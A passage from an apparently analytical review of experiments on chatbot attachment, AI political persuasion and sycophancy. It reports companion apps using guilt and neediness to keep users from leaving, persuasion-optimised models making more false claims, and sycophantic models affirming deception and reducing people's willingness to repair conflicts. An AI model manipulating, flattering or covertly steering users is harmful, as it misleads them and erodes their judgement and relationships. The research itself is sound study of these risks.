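The effect on people's comfort with asking others for advice is more worrying. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants before and after the trial how comfortable they would be seeking advice from an AI chatbot, an acquaintance, a friend and an expert. By the end, they were more comfortable asking the chatbot than any of the people. Comfort with asking people fell during the week in the control and memory groups. In the group whose model worked from a questionnaire, comfort with asking friends and experts held steady, perhaps because a model that repeats a user's questionnaire answers seems less like a person and so is a poorer substitute for one.

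If that decline is real and lasts, it matters for the fourth of the five claims, since friends are among the rival sources that might cancel out an assistant's slant. But the trial had no group that went without AI, so the decline might have come from spending five days dwelling on strained friendships, which could make anyone warier of asking a friend for advice. The trial also recorded only how comfortable people said they felt, not whether they actually stopped contacting friends or family.

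### When people choose how much to talk

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of ChatGPT run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers assigned 981 people to nine combinations of mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and conversation type (personal, impersonal or open-ended). Participants were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and could continue for as long as they liked.

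In the revised version of the paper, none of the assigned conditions significantly affected loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse. A companion paper by Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, had reported that voice was associated with better wellbeing once the researchers controlled for how long people talked. That adjustment is risky because people chose how long to talk after they knew whether they had a voice or a text box. Voice and text users who talked for the same length of time may be quite different people, so comparing them loses the benefit of random assignment.

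The same problem affects the link between heavy use and dependence. Long conversations might make people lonely, loneliness might lead people to have long conversations, or a bad month might cause both. Phang and colleagues found that people who were lonelier at the start had worse outcomes, so at least some of the pattern existed before the trial. The trial by Kirk and colleagues is more convincing about causes because participants had so little freedom.

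*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) tested Replika, a companion app that ought to produce stronger attachment than a general-purpose assistant. The study randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. It is the only one of the four trials with a comparison group that did something other than talk to an AI. Among the 155 who finished, Replika made no significant difference to loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends. After one and two weeks, the Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game group, but the difference had disappeared by day 21.

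Four weeks later, the researchers asked participants whether they had continued, and 65 people in each group replied. In the word-game group, 40 (62%) had kept playing after the trial ended. In the Replika group, 14 (22%) had kept using the app, and only six of them described their use as ongoing. This is good evidence that most people who try a companion app do not get hooked. It is weaker evidence against a susceptible minority getting hooked, because those six are about 9% of the Replika respondents, and a product that kept 9% of the people who tried it would be very successful.

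With about 78 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only fairly large effects, of roughly 0.45 standard deviations. Among the Replika users, Guingrich and Graziano did find that those who wanted company more at the start were more inclined to see the chatbot as humanlike, and that those who saw it as humanlike reported larger effects on their social lives, mostly good ones. Their scores on a separate social health scale showed no such link, so the effects may have been largely in how people interpreted the experience.

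### What companion apps do at the goodbye

A provider's product can keep people talking even before they become attached to it. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six popular companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with the app and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used an emotional tactic to delay the exit, such as guilt, neediness or a hint of something left unsaid. The rates ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which is owned by a public benefit corporation focused on wellness, used none of these tactics.

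The audit doesn't establish whether anyone intended the clinging. A company may have designed it, or a model trained on human writing may have picked it up from fictional lovers. On some of these apps, users write the characters themselves. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without clinging to them.

To see whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. People stayed for an average of 16 seconds after a neutral reply. After the most effective reply, in which the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.2. Curiosity explained much of this increase, and enjoyment explained none of it. The pushier replies drew extra messages partly by making people angry. Three-quarters of those who wrote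 back after a manipulative reply said again that they were leaving.

Keeping people for an extra 80 seconds is not much influence. But a further experiment found that the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it did not appear to depend on a bond. When De Freitas and colleagues showed the replies to another 1,137 people, the needy and controlling ones made them more inclined to abandon the app, while the "one more thing" reply, which had held people longest, did not. The researchers did not audit general-purpose assistants, which are what most people use when they turn to AI for support.

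### How training on approval could select for attachment

A company can make users attached to its assistant without aiming to. The ratings that providers train on mostly come from single interactions, which is when a warm model is most attractive, as Kirk and colleagues point out. By their figures, a provider that compared warm and cold models after one conversation would measure an 11-point advantage in engagement for the warm model, but that advantage averaged 7.4 points over the month and was 4 points by the end.

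Suppose that a provider repeatedly tests two versions of its assistant and keeps the one people prefer. The warmer version wins more often, so the next pair starts out warmer. These tests don't detect that some users will be sadder four weeks later, when the conversations stop. Eventually people find the assistant cloying and no longer prefer the warmer version. In the trial, this happened at a dose of around 0.5, which was also where attachment peaked. A provider that trained only for what people enjoy could therefore unintentionally settle on roughly the level of warmth that causes the most attachment.

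The trend across the 100 models fits this account but doesn't prove it, because companies also give their assistants friendly personalities on purpose. The account also depends on what the raters judge. People did not find warm models more helpful, so a provider that asked raters only which answer was more helpful would be less likely to end up with a warm model. But raters who only click thumbs up or thumbs down may not separate warmth from helpfulness so clearly.

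Collecting feedback over a longer period would correct some of this. People warmed to the cold models over the month, and if both trends had continued in a straight line, the two kinds of model would have been equally engaging after about two more weeks. But a provider that rewards a model for how often people return could select for the pattern that Kirk and colleagues call a sign of dependency, in which people keep coming back to something they like less than they used to.

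### What a month of paid conversation leaves out

Twenty-one sessions of five to ten minutes add up to three and a half hours at most. Someone who talks to an assistant for half an hour every night reaches that total in a week. The trials therefore cover only the beginning of a relationship. After that, the novelty might wear off and most people might drift away, as most of the Replika group did, or the sadness at parting might keep growing for those who stay.

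Paying volunteers makes this harder to judge, because bored volunteers keep coming back when ordinary users would delete the app. The averages include many people who would never have become regular users, which probably understates how attached regular users are. They also include people who kept talking long enough to feel anything only because they were paid, which overstates how many would get that far on their own. Asking volunteers every Friday whether they will miss the model may also lead them to think they should.

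People outside the trials also choose the assistant and personality that suit them, whereas participants were assigned a level of warmth at random. Someone who finds a dose of 1 repellent can avoid it, while someone who loves it can have it every day. We can therefore learn little from the average response to each dose about the people who would seek out the strongest one.

A provider could run a better experiment by randomly varying the assistant's warmth among consenting users, without paying them to return. It could follow them for several years, including through changes of model, which four-week trials don't cover. OpenAI, which helped run the ChatGPT trial, has more than enough users for this.

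## Persuasion experiments: how far conversations move opinions and actions

The policy ratings from the trial by Kirk and colleagues are still unpublished, so most of the evidence on persuasion by AI comes from people who talked to a model once, usually for less than ten minutes, with no earlier relationship. This evidence shows how far an assistant can influence an attentive stranger, which is a starting point for judging whether a bond would add to that influence.

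Nearly all of these experiments share a design. Suppose that a participant rates their agreement with a statement about rent control on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers have instructed a model to argue for one side. The participant talks to it for a few minutes and then rates the statement again. Other participants, chosen at random, have a neutral conversation or none at all. If agreement afterwards averages 58 in the first group and 49 in the second, the persuasion effect is 9 points:

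persuasion effect = average opinion after the persuasive conversation − average opinion in the comparison group

Researchers need a comparison group because people's answers also change for reasons unrelated to the conversation. Someone who answers 95 in a moment of irritation will probably answer a little lower ten minutes later, whatever the model wrote in between.

### Conversations, messages and advertisements

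*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is by far the largest of these studies. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 UK adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models, from small open-source systems to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Participants could collect their fee after two turns, but conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The average persuasion effect across the conditions was 9.4 points, and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the model's side.

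Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by the same model instead of talking to it. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5 (about 10.5 points versus 6.9). So most of the effect came from arguments that a written message could also deliver, but the chance to reply added a good deal. However, in a smaller experiment, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle and colleagues found effects of 2.5 to 4 points and no sign that interaction or tailoring was more persuasive than one generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues had many more participants and could detect smaller differences, so their result deserves more weight.

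To compare chatbots with campaign advertisements, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested four models in August 2025 against a video of 30 to 60 seconds in which a person argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. The conversations raised the share of Americans who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, and the video by 13.5. These figures measure changes in the share of people in favour, so they are not comparable with points on an opinion scale. The conversations must also have taken several times as long as the video, since the chatbots wrote a median of 614 words. A campaign that could hold a voter's attention for only a minute might still do better with the video.

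### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the participant. The table gives the extra persuasive effect of each change.

| Change | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training | 1.59 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 3.50 |
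| Picking the reply with the highest predicted effect, open-source models | 2.32 |
| Picking the reply with the highest predicted effect, commercial models | 0.63 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence instead of a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 |

The largest difference in the table is between two versions of GPT-4o. As far as the researchers could tell, the versions were the same size and differed only in post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes how a model responds. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model would need more than a hundred times the computing power of today's largest to gain as much from size alone. A provider can therefore make its assistant considerably more persuasive in a routine update, and may not know it unless it runs a test like this one.

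The researchers also tried to train for persuasion directly. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to build a second model that predicted how far each reply would shift the other person's opinion. At every turn of a new conversation, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one predicted to shift opinion the most. This raised the effect of a small open-source Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. The method resembles the training on approval that providers already do, except that the target is a change of opinion rather than a thumbs-up. Training models to imitate some 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no significant difference.

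Personalisation helped little, adding no more than a point in any version. In the simplest version the model received the participant's starting opinion and their own explanation of it, and in later versions it could also use nine further details such as age, ideology and party. Other experiments have given mixed results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones, and another that found only small effects. These results don't show how much an assistant's memory would add, because a year of evening conversations about work and family contains far more information than a starting opinion and nine details.

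The most effective of the eight prompts, which told the model to supply facts and evidence, had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic prompt to be as persuasive as possible. On average, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader first asks about the other person's views and listens, did significantly worse than the basic prompt. This strategy is the closest of the eight to what a confidant does, so its poor result is some evidence against the idea that assistants persuade through intimacy. But the experiment tested only a few minutes of scripted listening from a stranger, which may be very different from months of being listened to by an assistant.

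The finding about facts does not hold consistently for newer models. Chen and colleagues gave the same information prompt to models released later in 2025 and found no overall advantage over a plain request to persuade. It helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 a little, but with GPT-5 it cut the shift in support from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 often urged people to act, such as by signing a petition or calling their state representative, and opinions changed more in conversations where it did this more. This correlation may not be causal, because a model may urge action in response to signs that someone is already being persuaded. Still, checking a model's facts may not always show how it persuades.

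### The cost in accuracy

Fact-checking software, which the researchers validated against two professionals, rated 81% of the models' claims accurate. The changes that made models more persuasive tended to lower that share. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. This version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate overall than the older, less persuasive version.

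The false claims do not seem to have made the conversations more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues instructed one model to use fabricated information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. The false claims probably appear because a model that has to keep producing evidence for one side runs out of good evidence. This makes the problem harder to solve, since a provider that forbids its model to lie and trains it only to be convincing could still end up with more falsehoods.

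Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated how persuasive someone could make an AI by combining the best model, prompt, training and personalisation. The 500 conversations they predicted would be most persuasive moved opinions by an average of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who were initially opposed. The models made an average of 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate.

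### Candidates and a ballot measure

People may hold firmer views about a presidential candidate than about an item of UK policy. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues therefore tested persuasion during three election campaigns, in a paper published in *Nature* in December 2025. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that in the American part, 2,306 citizens gave their likelihood of voting for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked to a model that argued for one of the two. The researchers told the model to be respectful and stick to facts, and participants knew it would try to persuade them.

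A pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes of conversation, according to Bailey and Torres (2025) in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. People who already favoured the model's candidate became only slightly firmer in their support. In Canada and Poland, opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). About one in 25 participants in the United States, and one in ten in Canada and Poland, said they had changed how they intended to vote, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*.

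The largest shift was among about 500 people who discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelics in Massachusetts, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. This fits the simplest explanation for the differences between countries, which is that people can learn most from a model about the subjects they know least about. By 2024 most Americans already knew a lot about Trump. An assistant's slant should therefore matter more in a vote on a county bond measure or a school board than in a presidential election, and voters are also most likely to want help with those local contests.

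Models that could not use evidence were less persuasive here too. In all three countries, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than models arguing for their opponents, although all were told to be truthful. Two campaigns that used the same assistant in the same way could therefore mislead their audiences to different degrees.

### From opinions to actions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a conversation can also get people to act, which takes more effort than changing a questionnaire answer by a few points. Models asked UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as voting reform, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter a name and an email address. The comparison group talked to a model about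 a neutral topic such as recycling.

In the first study, with 8,000 participants, the persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points. It also led people to give about 8 pence more of their bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition. The second study, with 9,950 responses, used newer models and tested prompts designed to produce action. Signing rose by 19.7 points. These are big effects for a seven-minute conversation, comparable to or larger than those in many earlier experiments on petitions, some of which used face-to-face canvassers. Part of the difference may be due to participants spending seven minutes thinking about the cause, which the comparison group did not do.

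The prompts and models that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most, as measured by signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first study and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Correlations based on so few conditions are imprecise, and the second study could have missed even a fairly strong relationship. The information prompt is clearer evidence of the difference. It was among the best for changing attitudes and the worst of the eight for signatures, though it still added 16.2 points. The best strategy for signatures, which let the model combine all the others, added 23.7 points.

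Attitudes also changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An assistant could therefore affect an election without changing anyone's mind. If it encouraged only one party's supporters to vote, polls might show no change in opinion, and an audit that looked only for slanted arguments could miss the influence. However, voting takes more effort than signing a petition, which participants in this experiment could do without leaving home.

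### After a month, and after ten

One month later, Hackenburg and colleagues again questioned some of the people who had talked to GPT-4o. In one set of conversations, 36% of the original effect remained, and in another, 42%. News Central TV reports that about a third of the effect remained among the American voters in the experiments by Lin and colleagues.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed participants for much longer. In September 2026 the researchers went back to 2,782 people who had discussed political issues with a model or a human persuader 5 to 10 months earlier, usually close to 10. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so 15% of it remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. A further experiment compared Claude Opus 4.6 with professional charity canvassers,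 and about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

If people lost 60% of the remaining effect every month, practically nothing would be left after ten months. The two projects used different models and participants, so combining their results is risky, but together they suggest that most of a shift fades within weeks and a small part lasts a long time. The confidence interval for the 1.9 points runs from 0.4 to 3.3, so the lasting part could be very small. An assistant that people talk to every day could repeat an argument before the first effect wore off, so its influence would not have to depend on the part that lasts. These follow-ups did not test how much the effects of repeated arguments add up.

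Changes in moral judgements may last longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 young adults rated on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a neutral one. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. Among the 47 people who came back about two weeks later, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the lenient conversations and was 6.81 at the follow-up. For the strict conversations, with only 26 people, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67.

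Neither of the later changes was statistically significant, so the researchers' claim that these effects grew over the two weeks is doubtful. Ratings of the acts that people had discussed with the neutral chatbot also fell by 0.17 points in that time, as much as the supposed growth in leniency. The data do support the claim that the shifts lasted. They may have lasted because few people hear anything more about a hypothetical case involving a manager's nephew, whereas anyone with a view on immigration will meet arguments against it within days.

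Participants may also not have noticed the chatbots' hidden purpose. They rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing, so the researchers infer that they were unaware of the influence. But people can like a chatbot while suspecting it has an agenda, so asking participants directly would have been a better test.

### Paid strangers and ordinary users

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part, most of them for money. Outside a survey, few people choose to spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot, and Hackenburg and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion. It is a serious obstacle for a campaign that has to attract voters to its own chatbot, but much less of one for the provider of an assistant that people already use every day. For example, Adam Johnson, the graphic designer from West Virginia,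 spent hours on his ballot with ChatGPT without being paid.

The researchers also instructed the models to persuade, which providers do not normally do. The results therefore measure what steering could achieve but don't show that assistants are already shifting opinions through drift. They also show that the models' own safeguards offer little protection against steering. In roughly 10,000 or more conversations across two experiments, Chen and colleagues found only one case in which a model declined to argue for its assigned side and discussed both instead.

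Nobody argued against the model during these conversations. In a real campaign, another assistant, a newspaper or a relative might make the opposite case the same evening. The follow-ups capture some of this because participants had returned to their ordinary lives, which may be one reason the effects shrank. But equal effort on both sides would not necessarily cancel out. When Chen and colleagues had models argue against whatever each participant believed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won over 26.2% more of the people who had opposed a liberal policy, but turned only 11.8% more of its supporters against it. The study covered only two policies, and the two groups already differed, so the gap may reflect the participants more than the model.

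Finally, the participants had no prior bond with the assistant that tried to persuade them. Someone who has confided in an assistant for months might trust its factual claims more, or might notice sooner when it starts trying to persuade them.

### Warnings and suspicion

People's beliefs about a model before a conversation strongly affect how far it moves their opinions. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short notice that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, opinions moved about 8.4 points towards the model's side without the notice. The general notice alone reduced this movement by 45.9%. Including people who were also told which side the model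 would argue for brought the reduction to 48.1%, so the extra detail made little difference.

The notice did not significantly lower people's trust in generative AI. This is encouraging, since a warning that put people off AI altogether would also deprive them of its accurate advice. But participants read the notice immediately before a conversation with a model that was trying to change their minds. If it appeared above every conversation about recipes and homework, people would probably stop reading it. A provider that had decided to steer its users would also have no reason to display it. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, people knew that the model would argue for a candidate and still moved by several points.

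Suspicion of political bias has a smaller effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans who held a common misconception about economics, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, discussed it with ChatGPT. The model had instructions to argue truthfully for the view most economists hold. Some participants first read a message saying that its training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. A stronger version of the message added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. The stronger version reduced persuasion by 28% and the milder one by 23%.

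People who saw the strong message wrote more and argued back more, rather than simply ignoring the model. Of these people, 22.1% abandoned the misconception entirely, compared with 34.4% of those who had read nothing about bias. Suspicion made people less receptive to accurate information here, and it may well do so whenever users judge an assistant by its presumed politics.

Politicians in both American parties already accuse AI models of bias, which could limit how far any one assistant can move the whole country in the same direction. These accusations would do less to protect people from an assistant they believe is on their side. If Republicans came to distrust ChatGPT and Democrats came to distrust Grok, Republicans would probably confide in Grok and Democrats in ChatGPT, and both groups would have little reason to be on guard.

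## Experiments on warmth, closeness and trust: whether reliance makes people easier to influence

The whole argument depends most on the claim that reliance makes people easier to influence. Knox and colleagues state this claim most directly. They hypothesize that AI companions will be even more persuasive than ordinary language models, because companions may know their users intimately and users become attached to them, but they leave this for others to test.

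How much someone knows about you doesn't determine how attached you are to them. A stranger who had read your diary would know a great deal about you, but you might be far more attached to a grandmother who can't remember what you do for a living. Experiments have tested only weak versions of knowledge and attachment, usually a short profile of the user for knowledge and a friendly tone for attachment.

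Reliance could also increase influence through exposure alone, without making anyone more persuadable. An assistant that someone talks to every night has 365 chances a year to influence them, which could add up even if each attempt works no better than it would on a stranger. The experiments below mostly concern the stronger idea that each attempt works better on someone who feels close to the assistant.

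### Greetings, praise and emojis

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) provides the best evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis. In the study, 407 UK adults read about Harborview, a fictional city that plans to build automatic flood barriers. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which had undisclosed instructions to argue that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterward, they made the decision and rated their confidence again.

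The assistant drew on the same counterarguments with everyone, and only the delivery varied. A warm assistant opened by praising the participant's question and scattered emojis through its answer. A tailored one announced that it would explain things in terms of the participant's job, studies or hobbies, and then did so. Some participants got both, and some got neither. The measure of persuasion was the fall in confidence:

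persuasion = confidence in the experts before − confidence in the experts after

The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Warmth alone and tailoring alone each reduced persuasion by about 7 points. The assistant that was both warm and tailored was 3.6 points less persuasive than the plain one, but this difference was not significant. Perhaps a reference to someone's hobbies suits a chatty assistant but seems odd from a formal one.

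People's decisions hardly depended on the assistant's delivery. In each of the four groups, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget now rejected it. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it now approved it. No group reconsidered the budget without an assistant, but random changes should have been less one-sided. The city was fictional, so participants had no firm views about it beforehand.

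The evidence that warmth backfires is weaker than the evidence that it didn't help. The study had about 100 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only effects somewhat larger than the ones it reported, and barely significant results in small studies tend to be overestimates. When Yazan and colleagues adjusted for the length and readability of the answers, the separate effects of warmth and tailoring were no longer significant.

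Their results on trust are also suggestive. People who considered the assistant competent moved further from the experts, while people who trusted it emotionally moved less, once the analysis accounted for both kinds of trust. This resembles the earlier finding that people take more advice from ChatGPT if they think it is intelligent, but not if they think it has feelings. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) cite that earlier study in *Technological folie à deux* and say there is limited direct evidence that seeing a chatbot as human makes people easier to sway. However, Harborview participants rated their trust after making their decisions, so the decisions may have affected their trust.

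The assistant's friendliness did not amount to a bond with participants. The plain assistant wasn't cold either, since participants rated its warmth above the midpoint of the scale. The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that a provider could make its assistant more persuasive just by making it sound friendlier. It is much weaker evidence about how easily an assistant could influence a user who has told it about her divorce every evening for six months.

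### Acting on personal advice

What people do matters more than a shift in their confidence. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a representative sample of 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

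People did not seem to be much more careful when more was at stake. They reported following over 60% of the advice that the researchers' software rated as high or very high stakes. Among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the model's advice.

These numbers don't measure influence. A man who already means to apologise to his brother may follow an assistant's advice to do so, even though the advice changed nothing. The trial had no group that thought about the same problems without an AI, so it can't show how many people would have acted the same way anyway. Some participants may also have told the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

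The trial does offer some support for the part of the hypothesis about knowledge. When GPT-4o received a participant's personal details and questionnaire answers, reported advice-following rose from 73.6% to 77.7%. The tailoring differed from the kind behind the Harborview result, which may explain why the two results look inconsistent. Yazan and colleagues added references to people's backgrounds to fixed arguments, whereas Luettgau and colleagues let the model change the advice itself, for instance by not recommending morning runs to somebody who works nights. Luettgau and colleagues suspect that the effect would be larger for an assistant that remembers hundreds of conversations. However, about three-quarters of people already followed the advice of an assistant they had just met, so a bond could add at most 26 percentage points on this measure.

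Influence is harder to find when money depends on the choice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with 572 people, some of whom acted as advisers. The others entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. They discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, with another participant or with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how much they decided to give. The groups, of about 150 people each, were too small to rule out a modest effect. Still, the result suggests that people do not necessarily follow the advice they prefer.

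The five-day trial at Google DeepMind comes closest to showing closeness and influence growing together. Participants came to feel closer to the model, and their willingness to accept and act on its suggestions rose by about 0.08 standard deviations per session. But they also came to see it as more competent over the same days, and Akbulut and colleagues did not vary how close people felt to it, so greater closeness may not have contributed to the increase.

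Their trial also gives a reason to be careful with single-session experiments. After the first conversation, people with a personalised model were 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations less willing to take its advice than the control group. One of these models had no earlier conversations to draw on yet, so its instructions to personalise may have put people off more than any information it had about them. By the fifth day, much of the gap had closed. People may get used to personalisation, and the penalty for tailoring in the Harborview experiment might have faded in the same way.

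### What flattery does to trust

Sycophancy can win people's trust without changing their minds, which complicates the link between trust and influence. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single interaction with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

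In one of these experiments, first reported in a 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their past over eight rounds of conversation with a model. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right than those who talked to a less agreeable one, and about half a point less willing to make amends. They still thought its answers were better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

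The study had no control group that went without AI. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) points out that comparing two models therefore cannot show how either affects people relative to no AI. Some of the difference may have arisen because the less agreeable model made people feel guilty.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed people for longer and did include a group without AI. The study assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or to no model, for three weeks. Those with a model discussed personal matters with it every other day. The sycophantic model made people feel better understood than the neutral one did, and gave them stronger intentions to act on its advice. By the end, its users were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it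 as from close friends and family. That gap was 0.37 points narrower than for users of the neutral model, on a seven-point scale.

They did not become more certain of their own views than people with the neutral model. Feeling understood statistically accounted for 59% of the narrower gap, whereas certainty did not explain it. So flattery seems to have affected whom people wanted to consult more than what they believed. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7, though they spent no less time with other people. (Feeling understood rose over the three weeks, even with the neutral model, but it fell during the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues. The two trials used different models, topics and schedules, and it is hard to tell which difference was responsible.)

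When another 500 people tried all three models without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, whereas people who chose the challenging model tended to say it gave the most objective advice. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, however, participants enjoyed an exaggeratedly sycophantic model less than an ordinary one and thought it less useful. The ordinary model was already fairly agreeable, so people may want some flattery but get tired of more.

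An assistant can earn trust by agreeing with someone, but it has to disagree with her to change her mind. A provider that wanted to influence users could have its assistant side with a user about her boss and her sister for a year, then disagree with her on one ballot measure. She might take the disagreement seriously because it was so rare, or she might feel betrayed. Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow advice that surprised them, but that is a correlation from a single conversation. None of these experiments tested an assistant that agreed for weeks and then disagreed.

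### Why agreement does not align opinions

An assistant that only confirms what each user already thinks leaves the average opinion of an evenly divided public where it was. If the public is unevenly divided, the pushes do not quite cancel. Suppose that a share p of voters supports a measure and that flattery moves every voter k points further towards their own side. Then

change in average opinion = k × p − k × (1 − p) = k(2p − 1)

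If 60% support the measure and k is 2 points, the average moves 0.4 points towards the majority. Nobody has changed sides, so the result of the vote changes only if flattery affects who turns out. The direction also depends on what the public already thinks, so a company that wanted the minority to win would be hindered by its own product's flattery.

Dohnány and colleagues, several of whom are psychiatrists, describe how such entrenchment could reinforce itself. For example, a user tells a chatbot that his colleagues may be plotting against him. The chatbot has learned to agree, so it treats the suspicion as reasonable. He takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and states the suspicion more firmly. The chatbot bases its next reply on the conversation, which now includes the firmer statement, and the cycle repeats. The user's attachment can grow the same way if the chatbot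 goes along with the belief that it cares about him.

A test of the idea used 300 simulated conversations of ten turns, with GPT-4o-mini playing both the user and the chatbot. More paranoia on either side led to more on the other. This shows that a language model adapts to what it reads, which is half of the proposed loop. It is poor evidence for the other half, how people respond, because a model played the person. Even if the loop works as described, it amplifies whatever each user brings to it, so two people who started on opposite sides of a question would end up further apart.

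When Conlon and Schwardmann tested real people, however, the opposite happened. Their 1,500 participants each made ten out of 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money, whether to support a public policy and how much to give a stranger. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. Then they either talked to an AI or went straight to the decision. The researchers measured polarisation as a gap:

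polarisation = average choice of people leaning up − average choice of people leaning down

The AI was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning. Yet talking to it narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations. When the researchers instructed the model to be more sycophantic, the gap narrowed less, but it was still not significantly wider than without AI. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the outcome, 82.3% expected AI to widen the gap. The most likely explanation is that even a flattering answer contains facts and considerations the user had not thought of. The AI also made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer.

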